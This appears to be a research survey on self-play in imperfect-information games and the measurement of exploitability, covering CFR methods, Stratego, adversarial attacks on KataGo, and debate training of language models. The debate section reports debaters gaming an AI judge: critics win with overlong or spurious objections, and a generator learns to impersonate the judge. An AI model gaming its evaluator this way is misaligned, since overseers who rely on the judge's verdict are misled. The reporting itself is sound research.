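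Very wide networks can also be analysed as kernel methods. Their weights move so little during training that each network behaves almost like a linear model whose features are the network's gradients at initialization. The theorem of Jin and colleagues for Markov games covers kernel classes, with an effective dimension in place of the number of features. A similar guarantee might hold for a wide network if it stayed close to its kernel approximation and the kernel class satisfied realizability and completeness. The algorithm would still have to search for the most optimistic function that fits the data, which ordinary training does not do.

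### Average strategies and current strategies

CFR's guarantee applies to the average strategy, which is hard to obtain from networks. Averaging their weights does not work. For example, a network that multiplies its two weights outputs 4 for the weights $(1,4)$ and for $(4,1)$, but 6.25 for their average. One solution is to store the network from every round and pick one at random before each game, which reproduces the average strategy exactly. Storing 1,000 rounds of a network with a billion 16-bit weights would take 2 terabytes.

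Deep CFR instead trains its final network on recorded move probabilities. The learner records Bob's probabilities while it traverses the game for Alice, sampling his moves from his current strategy. It therefore reaches each of Bob's decisions more often in rounds when his strategy was more likely to make the moves leading there, which gives each round the correct weight. Training this network adds a further approximation error.

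Other methods aim to make the current strategy converge. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024), an earlier version of the policy gradient paper already discussed, reviews such results. Among these, Lee and colleagues prove that the current strategy converges in extensive-form games, but they assume a unique equilibrium and compute counterfactual values without sampling.

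QFR, by Mingyang Liu and colleagues, learns from single games. Unlike the tabular learners, it doesn't divide by the probability that the player's own moves led to a decision, only by the probability of the move chosen there. It also adds a regulariser that favours random play and forces both players to explore, so that every information set has some minimum probability of being reached.

The theorem bounds the sum, over $T$ rounds, of the distance between the current strategies and the equilibrium of the regularised game. With learning rates of order $1/\sqrt T$, the bound is of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average distance is therefore at most of order $1/\sqrt T$, and the strategies in at least one round must be that close to the equilibrium. This is called best-iterate convergence, and it does not guarantee that the final strategies are close. The regularised equilibrium's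 exploitability in the original game is proportional to the strength $\tau$ of the regulariser.

The proof assumes a table in which each information set has its own strategy and learning rate, and an update changes only the information sets visited in the latest game. A network breaks this separation because each update also changes its behaviour at other information sets. The proof also requires early decisions to change more slowly than later ones, so that the problem stays nearly stable while the later ones are learned. If each decision had to change at half the rate of the next, the first of 200 tokens would learn about $10^{60}$ times more slowly than the last. Mingyang Liu and colleagues used the same learning rate everywhere in their experiments on four small games, and QFR still performed well, so this condition may be needed only for the proof.

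The exploration requirement is harder to dismiss because the bound grows in inverse proportion to the minimum probability with which the opponent's moves lead to each information set. If Bob can send $10^{470}$ messages, at least one has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$, and so does the information set where Alice must answer it.

Mingyang Liu and colleagues suggest finding the best round by computing exploitability regularly during training. This is practical only when the game is small enough to compute an exact best response.

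## Experiments in games small enough to measure exploitability

In a game with up to a few tens of millions of information sets, a computer can calculate the exact best response to a trained network. Researchers can therefore train a network by self-play and plot its exploitability against the amount of play to see whether exploitability falls towards zero. This measurement requires no assumptions about the function class.

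To find Alice's best response, the program runs Bob's network at all of his information sets and then works backwards from the end of the game, keeping the move with the highest counterfactual value at each of Alice's information sets. It finds Bob's best response the same way. The calculation includes positions that never came up in training.

Measuring exploitability requires going through every information set, so it is possible only in games small enough for a tabular method. An exploitability curve can show that a method approaches equilibrium in one such game, but not how much more play the method would need in a larger one.

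### Five test games

Until recently, most exact measurements of exploitability came from tiny games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, list the games in which earlier papers reported exact exploitability. The most common is Leduc poker, with 936 information sets, and the largest has 24,576. They consider such games a poor test of networks, because a learner keeps returning to the same few information sets and can fit each one precisely. In a large game, it has to play well at information sets it has never visited.

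They therefore wrote fast exploitability programs for five larger games. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns raising a bid, which is a claim about how many dice show a given face, until one player challenges. A player's information set consists of her roll, one of 15 possibilities, and the bids so far. The 20 possible bids have a fixed order, so there are $2^{20}$ bid histories and about 15.7 million information sets. The other four games are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex on a three-by-three board, in which players cannot see each other's marks. A player who picks an occupied cell must choose another, except in the "abrupt" versions, where she loses her turn.

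The table also lists the exploitability that three tabular solvers reached after 512 iterations. Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as half the quantity in the first section, and all figures below use their definition. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and there are no draws, an exploitability of 0.12 means that a best-responding opponent who plays each side half the time would win 56% of games.

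| Game | Information sets (millions) | Value to first player | Fictitious play | CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 | 0.02 | – | – | – |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 | 1 | below $10^{-6}$ | below $10^{-6}$ | below $10^{-6}$ |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 | 0.38 | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 | 0.67 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 | 0.55 | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

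In fictitious play, each player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. Even with a table and exact best responses, it converges slowly in three of the games. Discounted CFR, which gives less weight to early regrets, nearly solves those three games.

Dark Hex is unusual because the first player can always win without randomising. The second player's strategy doesn't affect exploitability, since she loses to a best response whatever she does.

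Liar's Dice could also be used to study scaling. The game has only 1,024 information sets when each player has one four-sided die, so researchers could train the same network on progressively larger versions. Rudolph and colleagues trained only on the version in the table.

### How importance weights create noise

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) was an early attempt to replace the table with networks. Each player has one network that learns a best response by ordinary reinforcement learning and another that approximates the average of her past best responses by imitating them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) reports that NFSP approached equilibrium in Leduc poker, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged.

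CFR usually converges faster than fictitious play but is harder to combine with neural networks. Deep CFR follows every move, but a learner that samples single paths must divide each payoff by the probability of its own moves. If Alice reaches a position through ten moves, each with probability 1/3, this multiplies the payoff by $3^{10}=59{,}049$.

Suppose the payoff at that position is always 1. Alice's estimate is then 59,049 in one game out of 59,049 and 0 in all the others. It is correct on average, but its standard deviation is about 243. To bring the standard error down to 0.1, she needs about 5.9 million games for this one position. The training data for a network would be almost all zeros, with an occasional very large number.

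*DREAM* (2020) reduces this noise with learned baselines. In a simplified version, a network predicts a payoff $b$ for the position, and the estimate is $b$ if the sampled path does not reach it and

$$b+59{,}049\,(1-b)$$

if it does. The average is still 1 for any $b$, so a poor prediction does not bias the estimate. With $b=0.9$, the standard deviation falls to 24, and 59,000 games are enough. A similar method without baselines performed poorly in DREAM's experiments.

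*ESCHER* (2022) removes the weights. It replaces the observed payoffs with a network's predicted values, and a player follows a fixed sampling policy while she is learning. Her own moves therefore lead to a given information set with the same probability in every round. Leaving out the weight multiplies all her regrets there by the same constant, which does not affect regret matching. When the values are exact and the regrets are stored in a table, regret is of order $\sqrt T$, with a constant that depends on the game and the sampling policy.

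This method has two drawbacks. Errors in the value network go directly into the regrets, whereas DREAM's estimates stay correct on average even if the baseline is wrong. The sampling policy must also reach every relevant position. If Alice chooses uniformly among three moves, she still reaches the position after ten moves only once in 59,049 games on average. The training targets are no longer huge, but examples of that position are just as rare.

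Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, in *Local and Adaptive Mirror Descents in Extensive-Form Games*, quantify the cost of a fixed sampling policy $\mu^s$. Up to logarithms, sampling adds an error of order $\sqrt{H\kappa T}$ to the regret over $T$ rounds in a game of length $H$, where

$$\kappa=\max_{\mu}\sum_{x,a}\frac{\mu(x,a)}{\mu^s(x,a)}$$

and $\mu(x,a)$ is the probability that the player's own choices under $\mu$ lead to information set $x$ and then move $a$. The smallest possible $\kappa$ is the total number of moves in the player's table. So even the best fixed sampling policy does not avoid the dependence on the table's size.

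The LocalOMD algorithm divides only by the probability of the current move, so the factor in the example is 3 instead of 59,049. In tabular experiments, it performed about as well as existing methods, and its loss estimates varied less.

### Generic policy gradients in the same games

Policy gradient methods do not need weights for whole paths. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary ones would do well if properly tuned, because they resemble magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a method with good results in small games. MMD chooses its next strategy as

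$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the value of move $a$. The second term pulls the strategy towards a reference $\rho$, often uniform play, and the third limits the change from the current strategy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, similarly rewards randomness through an entropy bonus and clips large updates.

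The comparison covered seven methods. The generic policy-gradient methods were MMD, PPO and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO that adds a separate training phase. The others were NFSP, ESCHER, PSRO (a neural double-oracle method) and regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), which penalises departures from a reference strategy and periodically resets that reference to the current strategy.

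For each method and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random settings with three seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds. Each of the 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps, and together they took more than 345,000 CPU hours. Abrupt Dark Hex has 27.3 million information sets, so a run can visit at most 37% of them, and the networks have to generalise to those it did not visit.

The three generic methods performed about equally and did best overall. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but were usually worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO was also weak in most games, and in the four board games only about a tenth of its settings brought exploitability below a threshold of 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the game. MMD reached an estimated exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex, measured with an approximate best response.

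The entropy bonus may explain why earlier papers found PPO so weak. Average exploitability was lowest with a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01.

### Theorems and tuning

The first argument for methods based on game theory is their convergence guarantees. MMD with a fixed reference and fixed regularisation is guaranteed to reach only a regularised equilibrium, which is generally still exploitable. The same is true of the policy gradient method of Mingyang Liu and colleagues, whose proof also assumes a tabular setting. PPO with a neural network has no general convergence theorem. A method that is behind after 10 million steps might therefore still do best in the long run, and preliminary experiments by Rudolph and colleagues suggested that all seven methods were still improving at that point.

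The methods had equal tuning budgets but may not have started from equally good settings. The generic methods started from an entropy coefficient of 0.05, taken from earlier work with MMD, while many of NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc poker. The search changed most settings by at most a factor of eight, so it would miss good values outside that range. This is less of a concern for ESCHER, because many of its defaults came from ESCHER's original experiments on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a larger version of Dark Hex.

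Rudolph and colleagues also point out that they tested only one method from each game-theoretic family, and that in two cases it was the original version. Dozens of later variants exist, and the comparison did not include DREAM. They present their results as evidence for their hypothesis rather than proof.

Fictitious play is slow even in tabular form, so NFSP may be limited by the algorithm it approximates. Tabular CFR does much better, so ESCHER's poor results more likely come from sampling, the networks or the settings. *BluffJAX* (2026) reports a similar problem with Deep CFR, which nearly converged within 100 iterations in the even smaller game of Kuhn poker but struggled in Leduc. Theorems that assume exact regrets give little assurance when a network predicts those regrets badly.

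The choice of games may also favour simple methods. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks, including these five games, pose little or no exploration challenge. It offers longer games in which exploitability can still be calculated quickly. Regularised policy gradients reached low exploitability in harder games with the help of starting positions based on data, though such starts can bias the learned equilibrium.

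### Newer methods

Policy gradients avoid path weights but still have noise from later random moves. In matching pennies, Alice secretly chooses heads or tails, then Bob chooses, and Alice wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. If Bob picks each side half the time, her two moves are equally good, but in every game her move looks either 1 better or 1 worse than average. This noise tends to fade in single-agent problems as the policy settles down, but it remains in equilibrium because the players keep randomising.

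In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) remove much of this noise with a network that takes both players' information as input and predicts the value of every move. Their method, VRPO, adds this correction to PPO. If the predictions are exact, Alice's estimated advantage in matching pennies is always 0, the correct value. Some noise remains when the predictions are imperfect.

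The experiments test VRPO in three of the games used by Rudolph and colleagues. The table shows mean exploitability with their standard settings. Unlike IPPO, MAPPO gives the network that estimates values both players' information during training.

| Method | Abrupt Dark Hex | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRPO | 0.079 | 0.090 | 0.092 |
| MAPPO | 0.125 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
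| IPPO | 0.138 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| PPG | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.116 |
| MMD | 0.139 | 0.120 | 0.115 |

VRPO is 17% to 36% better than the next-best method in these games, but part of this lead depends on tuning. If each method uses the best of four regularisation strengths, the lead shrinks to 9%, 14% and 3%, and the 3% lead is within the noise. If each method uses its best result from three separate parameter sweeps, VRPO leads by 15% to 26%. VRPO is also more sensitive to regularisation strength. At the weakest setting, it was the worst of the five methods in every game, with exploitability between 0.23 and 0.33.

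Fan and Farina report that even their baselines beat the 2025 results. They changed both the network and the amount of play, so it is unclear which change mattered more. Each run played about 4.1 million games. A board game takes at least five moves to win, so a run includes more than 20 million moves, at least twice the earlier budget. The new paper is not an independent replication, because Farina is an author of both. It leaves out NFSP, ESCHER and R-NaD, so it doesn't retest whether generic methods beat game-theoretic ones.

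*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026), from a separate group, compared MMD with R-NaD and got mixed results. MMD converged faster in the small games. In Goofspiel with 13 cards, R-NaD's exploitability was about 0.18 and MMD's 0.37. In Battleship, MMD was slightly ahead, with 0.51 against R-NaD's 0.58, but the ranges across seeds overlapped. These two games are too large to calculate exploitability exactly, so Holeček and Lisý trained ten PPO opponents against each side of every final strategy and used the most successful one. The figures are therefore lower bounds. MMD used the same generic settings in every game, which may have held it back.

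Their own method learns a model of the game's rules from both players' observations, then trains mostly on games simulated with that model. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, R-NaD with this model matched the final exploitability of ordinary R-NaD with about a quarter as much real play. In 13-card Goofspiel, it lowered estimated exploitability from 0.18 to 0.08, but its win rate in direct matches hardly differed from that of the model-free methods.

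### Changing the network but not the game

Theorems about function approximation predict that exploitability depends on how well the function class fits the game. Testing this requires varying the features or the network while keeping the game the same. Neither of the two policy gradient comparisons does this. Rudolph and colleagues gave every method three layers of 512 units, and Fan and Farina used one architecture throughout.

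It is therefore unclear why these networks stop at an exploitability of around 0.1. The network may be unable to represent a better strategy, training may be too short, or the regularisation may keep play too random. In Fan and Farina's results, the strength of regularisation affected exploitability. For MAPPO in Abrupt Dark Hex, exploitability was 0.134, 0.095, 0.115 and 0.203 as the strength rose from 0.02 to 0.2.

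To separate the first explanation from the others, one could train the same network to imitate the near-equilibrium strategy from discounted CFR at every information set, then measure the exploitability of the imitation. If this were also about 0.1, the network itself would probably be the limit. Neither paper reports such a test.

Some smaller experiments vary the approximation within one game. In the clearest example, the regression CFR experiment by D'Orazio and colleagues, richer features lowered exploitability. But the experiment involved no sampling, so it does not show how errors from features combine with errors from sampling.

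*Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) varies the size of a learned abstraction, which groups similar information sets, and measures how exploitable the resulting strategies are in the original game. A tabular solver computes each strategy in the abstract game. In Oshi-Zumo, a bidding game, one way of grouping modeled the game perfectly with an abstraction size of five, even though up to 625 information sets can share the same public history, so some games evidently have a much simpler structure than the size of their tables would imply.

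In five-card Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý's method performed about equally well whether it received a full description of the information set or only the latest card and result, presumably because the network could remember earlier turns. In Leduc, changes to the learned model had a large effect. With the default settings, the model could not properly distinguish the possible deals, and exploitability was higher than without a model. Weakening the penalties in the model's training removed most of this increase.

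These experiments show that a better approximation can lower exploitability. They do not measure realizability or completeness, so they cannot show how fast exploitability grows with misspecification. It could grow in proportion, as in the bound of Jin and colleagues for Markov games, or much more slowly.

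## Evidence from large games and language-model self-play

Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game as large as Go, so researchers train an approximate one. They freeze the system under test and train a second learner to beat it as often as possible. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) combines reinforcement learning with search to train this opponent. Its estimates converged to the true exploitability in small games, and the method learned to exploit both weak and strong systems in large ones, including a version of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play.

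A best response does at least as well as any opponent that training finds, so a trained opponent's win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and suppose the trained opponent wins a share $w$ of its games, playing each side half the time. Exploitability is then at least $2w-1$. If the opponent wins 80% of games, exploitability is at least 0.6. If it wins only 15%, the bound is −0.7, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative. The opponent may have missed a weakness because its training was too short or started too far from it.

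Improvement, resistance to attack and closeness to equilibrium need different evidence. Matches against people or earlier versions can show that a system improved, but they don't show that it is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that switches from always playing rock to always paper, then always scissors, beats its previous version each time but remains as exploitable as possible. To show that a system is hard to exploit, someone has to attack it with a stated budget and fail. Proving that it is close to equilibrium would require computing an exact best response or a theorem that covers the network.

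### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in one of more than $10^{33}$ ways, then moves them to capture the other side's flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepNash, a large neural version of R-NaD, one of the methods in the small-game comparison. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash ranked third on the online platform Gravon and beat existing bots in nearly every match. DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash's play converges to a Nash equilibrium. It inferred that DeepNash was very hard to exploit and cited the ranking against humans as a sign of this, though the ranking only measures strength against the people who happened to play.

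In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) doubt that the ranking shows even top human strength. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 ranked games in April 2022, but most players had left Gravon by then. Its opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and use it again. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won. When Sokota and colleagues asked for a match, DeepMind replied that the code no longer works, which would also prevent anyone from training an opponent against it.

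Their own system, Ataraxos, learned from 163 million games of self-play. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and each update shifts probability towards decisions that led to wins. Training starts with large updates and a strong penalty that keeps play random, and both shrink as it continues. When Sokota and colleagues relaxed the penalty too quickly, play lost its randomness and often became easy to exploit. Training cost less than \$8,000, while they estimate that training DeepNash cost at least \$3 million.

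Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. This was a better test for weaknesses than the Gravon games because Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to study it and earned \$100 for each win. Counting draws as half a win, he scored 15%, which gives no positive lower bound on exploitability. At the 2025 world championship, visitors won 2 of 40 games against the program. In Barrage Stratego, a version with 8 pieces a side, Niemeijer scored 45% over 50 games against the network without search, then 33% against the full system.

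Few systems have faced such a motivated human opponent, but 20 games give little opportunity to discover an unusual strategy. The main paper reports matches against people and existing bots, but none against an opponent trained to exploit the final system. One possible weakness is the search. Before each move, Ataraxos guesses the hidden pieces and simulates what would follow, assuming in both steps that the opponent plays as Ataraxos would. A penalty keeps the chosen move close to what the network would have played without search. When Sokota and colleagues removed this penalty, the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the network's 2,095 without search. They attribute the drop to the search overfitting to quirks of the network that other opponents do not share. An opponent trained to play unlike Ataraxos might cause similar errors even with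 the penalty in place.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a strong agent for a real-time strategy game that also has hidden information, trained using only policy gradients and a reward for winning. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the game's two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. These scores show strength against people, but a program trained specifically to beat the agent might win more than the 26% and 36% of games that the human players won.

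### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned by self-play and picks its moves with a tree search guided by its network. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of it. The adversaries started from random weights, faced gradually stronger versions of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They could query KataGo's network on any position, which let them predict KataGo's replies during their own search.

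The first adversary, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early under the computer rules for scoring. Because one could dismiss these wins as a technicality, Tony Wang and colleagues also tested a version of KataGo that could not pass while passing could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against that version.

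A second round of training produced an adversary that exploits a deeper flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman. This proves an exploitability of at least 0.95, compared with about 0.1 for the better networks in the small games. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo, so the usual ranking of players by strength would never have revealed the weakness.

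KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of these games, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the group. Theorems that rely on average training error do not rule out this kind of failure. KataGo rarely creates such rings when playing against itself, so self-play provides little data about them. Search helps less than one might expect because it uses the same mistaken network to evaluate future positions.

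From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of self-play games from ring positions. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the retrained networks at 32 search steps. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 steps, using a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: more training on such positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. The table shows how newly trained or retrained adversaries did against each program. The lower bounds assume that the adversary played each colour equally often, and they ignore sampling error.

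| Program | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Exploitability at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | 0.44 |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 0.30 |
| Trained on more such positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 0.12 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 0.62 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | No bound from this rule |
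| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 0.56 |

Even the 42% result is evidence of a flaw, because Go has no chance or hidden information. If draws are impossible, one colour can always win with perfect play, and an equilibrium player never loses with that colour. If an adversary won 42% of games with each colour, exploitability would be at least 0.42, because a best response would win every game with the favoured colour and at least 42% with the other.

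The defences made attacks harder but did not prevent them. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096, although it had used less than 5% as much computation as its victim. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, but that the defence generalises poorly. KataGo had to learn each successive ring almost separately, though people hardly notice the difference between them. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 steps against the December 2023 network with an entirely different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

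The transformer experiment changed the function class but kept self-play, and the weakness survived, so convolutional networks are not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, though they do not rule out that a deeper transformer would do better. Retrained networks learned to handle the rings they had seen, so the function class can represent correct answers for those positions. Self-play never required the network to learn a rule that covers all rings.

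More search helps KataGo against these attacks, but the original adversary still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo searched for 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker also had access to KataGo's network. This is a more serious objection to treating the weakness as a practical danger, but it doesn't affect the lower bound, since a best response may use complete knowledge of the strategy it faces. Once the flaw was known, exploiting it didn't require access to the network. A Go expert among the authors studied the recorded games and then won more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot online without computer help. The adversary also beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, in 6.1% and 3.5% of games, without having trained against them.

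Go programs may still be unusually vulnerable. Tony Wang and colleagues suggest that counterfactual regret minimisation, regularised methods like DeepNash's, and training against a population of opponents may be more robust. The Stratego results fit this suggestion but do not test it. KataGo had been in public use since 2019 without anyone reporting the ring attack, so a few dozen games against people could easily miss a comparable flaw in Ataraxos.

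### Debaters trained by self-play

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate QuALITY questions. As in the earlier test with gpt-3.5 models, one copy defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one, and the judge could not read the story. Each copy wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a reply. The judge was a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo model. Each debater's reward was the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer.

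The update was a variant of direct preference optimisation, which shows a model two possible speeches and raises the probability of the better one, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. Arnesen and colleagues generated both speeches from the same point in a debate and estimated the reward $r$ of each by playing the debate to its end. The model then learned to prefer the first speech with probability

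$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(r_0-r_1)}}.$$

For example, rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of 80%, whereas the standard method would treat the first speech as simply better. Because training keeps the model near its starting point, any equilibrium it approached would be regularised.

The final debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time and an average checkpoint 67% of the time. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, but it did not rise when a single model learned to persuade the same judge without an opponent. Refutation seems to have contributed little, since the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two one-sided cases written independently. Arnesen and colleagues measured skill with a tournament between checkpoints, and the main paper reports no opponent trained against the final debater. A checkpoint from the same training run is unlikely to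 find a weakness that the run never explored.

The newer experiment by Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and reinforcement learning. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model was both generator and critic, and the weaker Flash Lite was the judge. For each update, the learner picked a turn at random, sampled several continuations from it and used their rewards to adjust the shared network. Peak accuracy on new mathematics problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without the critic. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. Accuracy with debate also held up under continued training, while the generator without a critic learned to impersonate the judge in almost all of its answers and became less accurate.

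Kenton and colleagues checked whether self-play had settled by pairing each generator with critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and vice versa. Win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of training, with no clear cycles, which suggests that neither side was still improving rapidly. However, comparisons between checkpoints 5% of training apart could miss a slow cycle, and two players can be stable against each other while both remain exploitable, as when KataGo and its copies never punished each other's mistakes with rings.

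They trained a critic on solutions from a frozen generator, which is the closest they came to a best-response test. But the critic was rewarded for classifying the solutions correctly or for convincing the judge of the truth, not for making the generator lose. The main paper doesn't report training a critic to beat the final generator, or a generator to beat the final critic. The critic's slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth doesn't show that the generator is hard to beat, since a misleading critique may be easier to learn.

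In preliminary runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost all prompts, because the judge favoured length. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training raised accuracy in mathematics but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls the exploitation of judges an open problem and tests panels of several judges. Adding a word limit or a new panel changes the game, so earlier evidence about exploitability doesn't carry over.

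### Other language games

Most other self-play between language models aims to improve reasoning. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains models on multi-turn, two-player zero-sum language games, using multi-agent reinforcement learning with the outcome of each game as the reward. Its main finding is that the skills transfer to reasoning tasks outside the games across several model families. This is evidence of better reasoning on those tasks, but a model could improve at them and still lose every game to an opponent that exploits a weakness in its play.

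*SPIRAL* also reports that training against a fixed opponent failed to develop these skills, while self-play kept improving them. A test of exploitability still requires a fixed opponent, because the aim is to beat one particular strategy. The findings that *SPIRAL* emphasises do not include a best response to its final model.

Related work applies self-play to other games. *SPADE* (2026) describes an earlier system, SPAG, that trained models on the zero-sum word game Adversarial Taboo, and *GameSmith* (2026) extends zero-sum self-play to synthesised games. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model both sets tasks and solves them, and each update follows the gradient of a weighted sum of the two roles' losses. The method also uses a self-reward. If both roles share this reward, their interests are no longer strictly opposed, and the argument that low regret leads to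 a Nash equilibrium does not apply.

### Testing a trained debater

The attack on KataGo suggests a direct test for debate. After training, one would freeze the generator and train a new critic against it with the same judge and word limit, then freeze the original critic and train a new generator against that. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the original generator and critic, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ the new ones, and $V$ the average share of the judge's votes for the generator. Exploitability is at least

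$$V(\hat\mu,\nu)-V(\mu,\hat\nu).$$

If the new generator won 70% of votes against the old critic, and the old generator won 40% against the new critic, exploitability would be at least 0.3. The test doesn't require knowing the value of the game, which is useful because the two roles differ.

The failure of a weak attack would be little evidence of robustness, so the attack's budget and starting point matter. The ring adversary used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training and began from random weights, which encouraged it to explore unusual strategies. Starting a debater from random weights would be impractical, because it would first have to learn to write. Starting from the trained critic would take less compute but might keep the attack close to arguments that the generator already handles. A failed attack would be more informative if it were tried from several starting points,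 including a language model with no debate training.

A pair of debaters with zero exploitability could still mislead the judge. For example, if the judge rewards length more than correctness and the rules don't limit length, the best critique may be a very long one.
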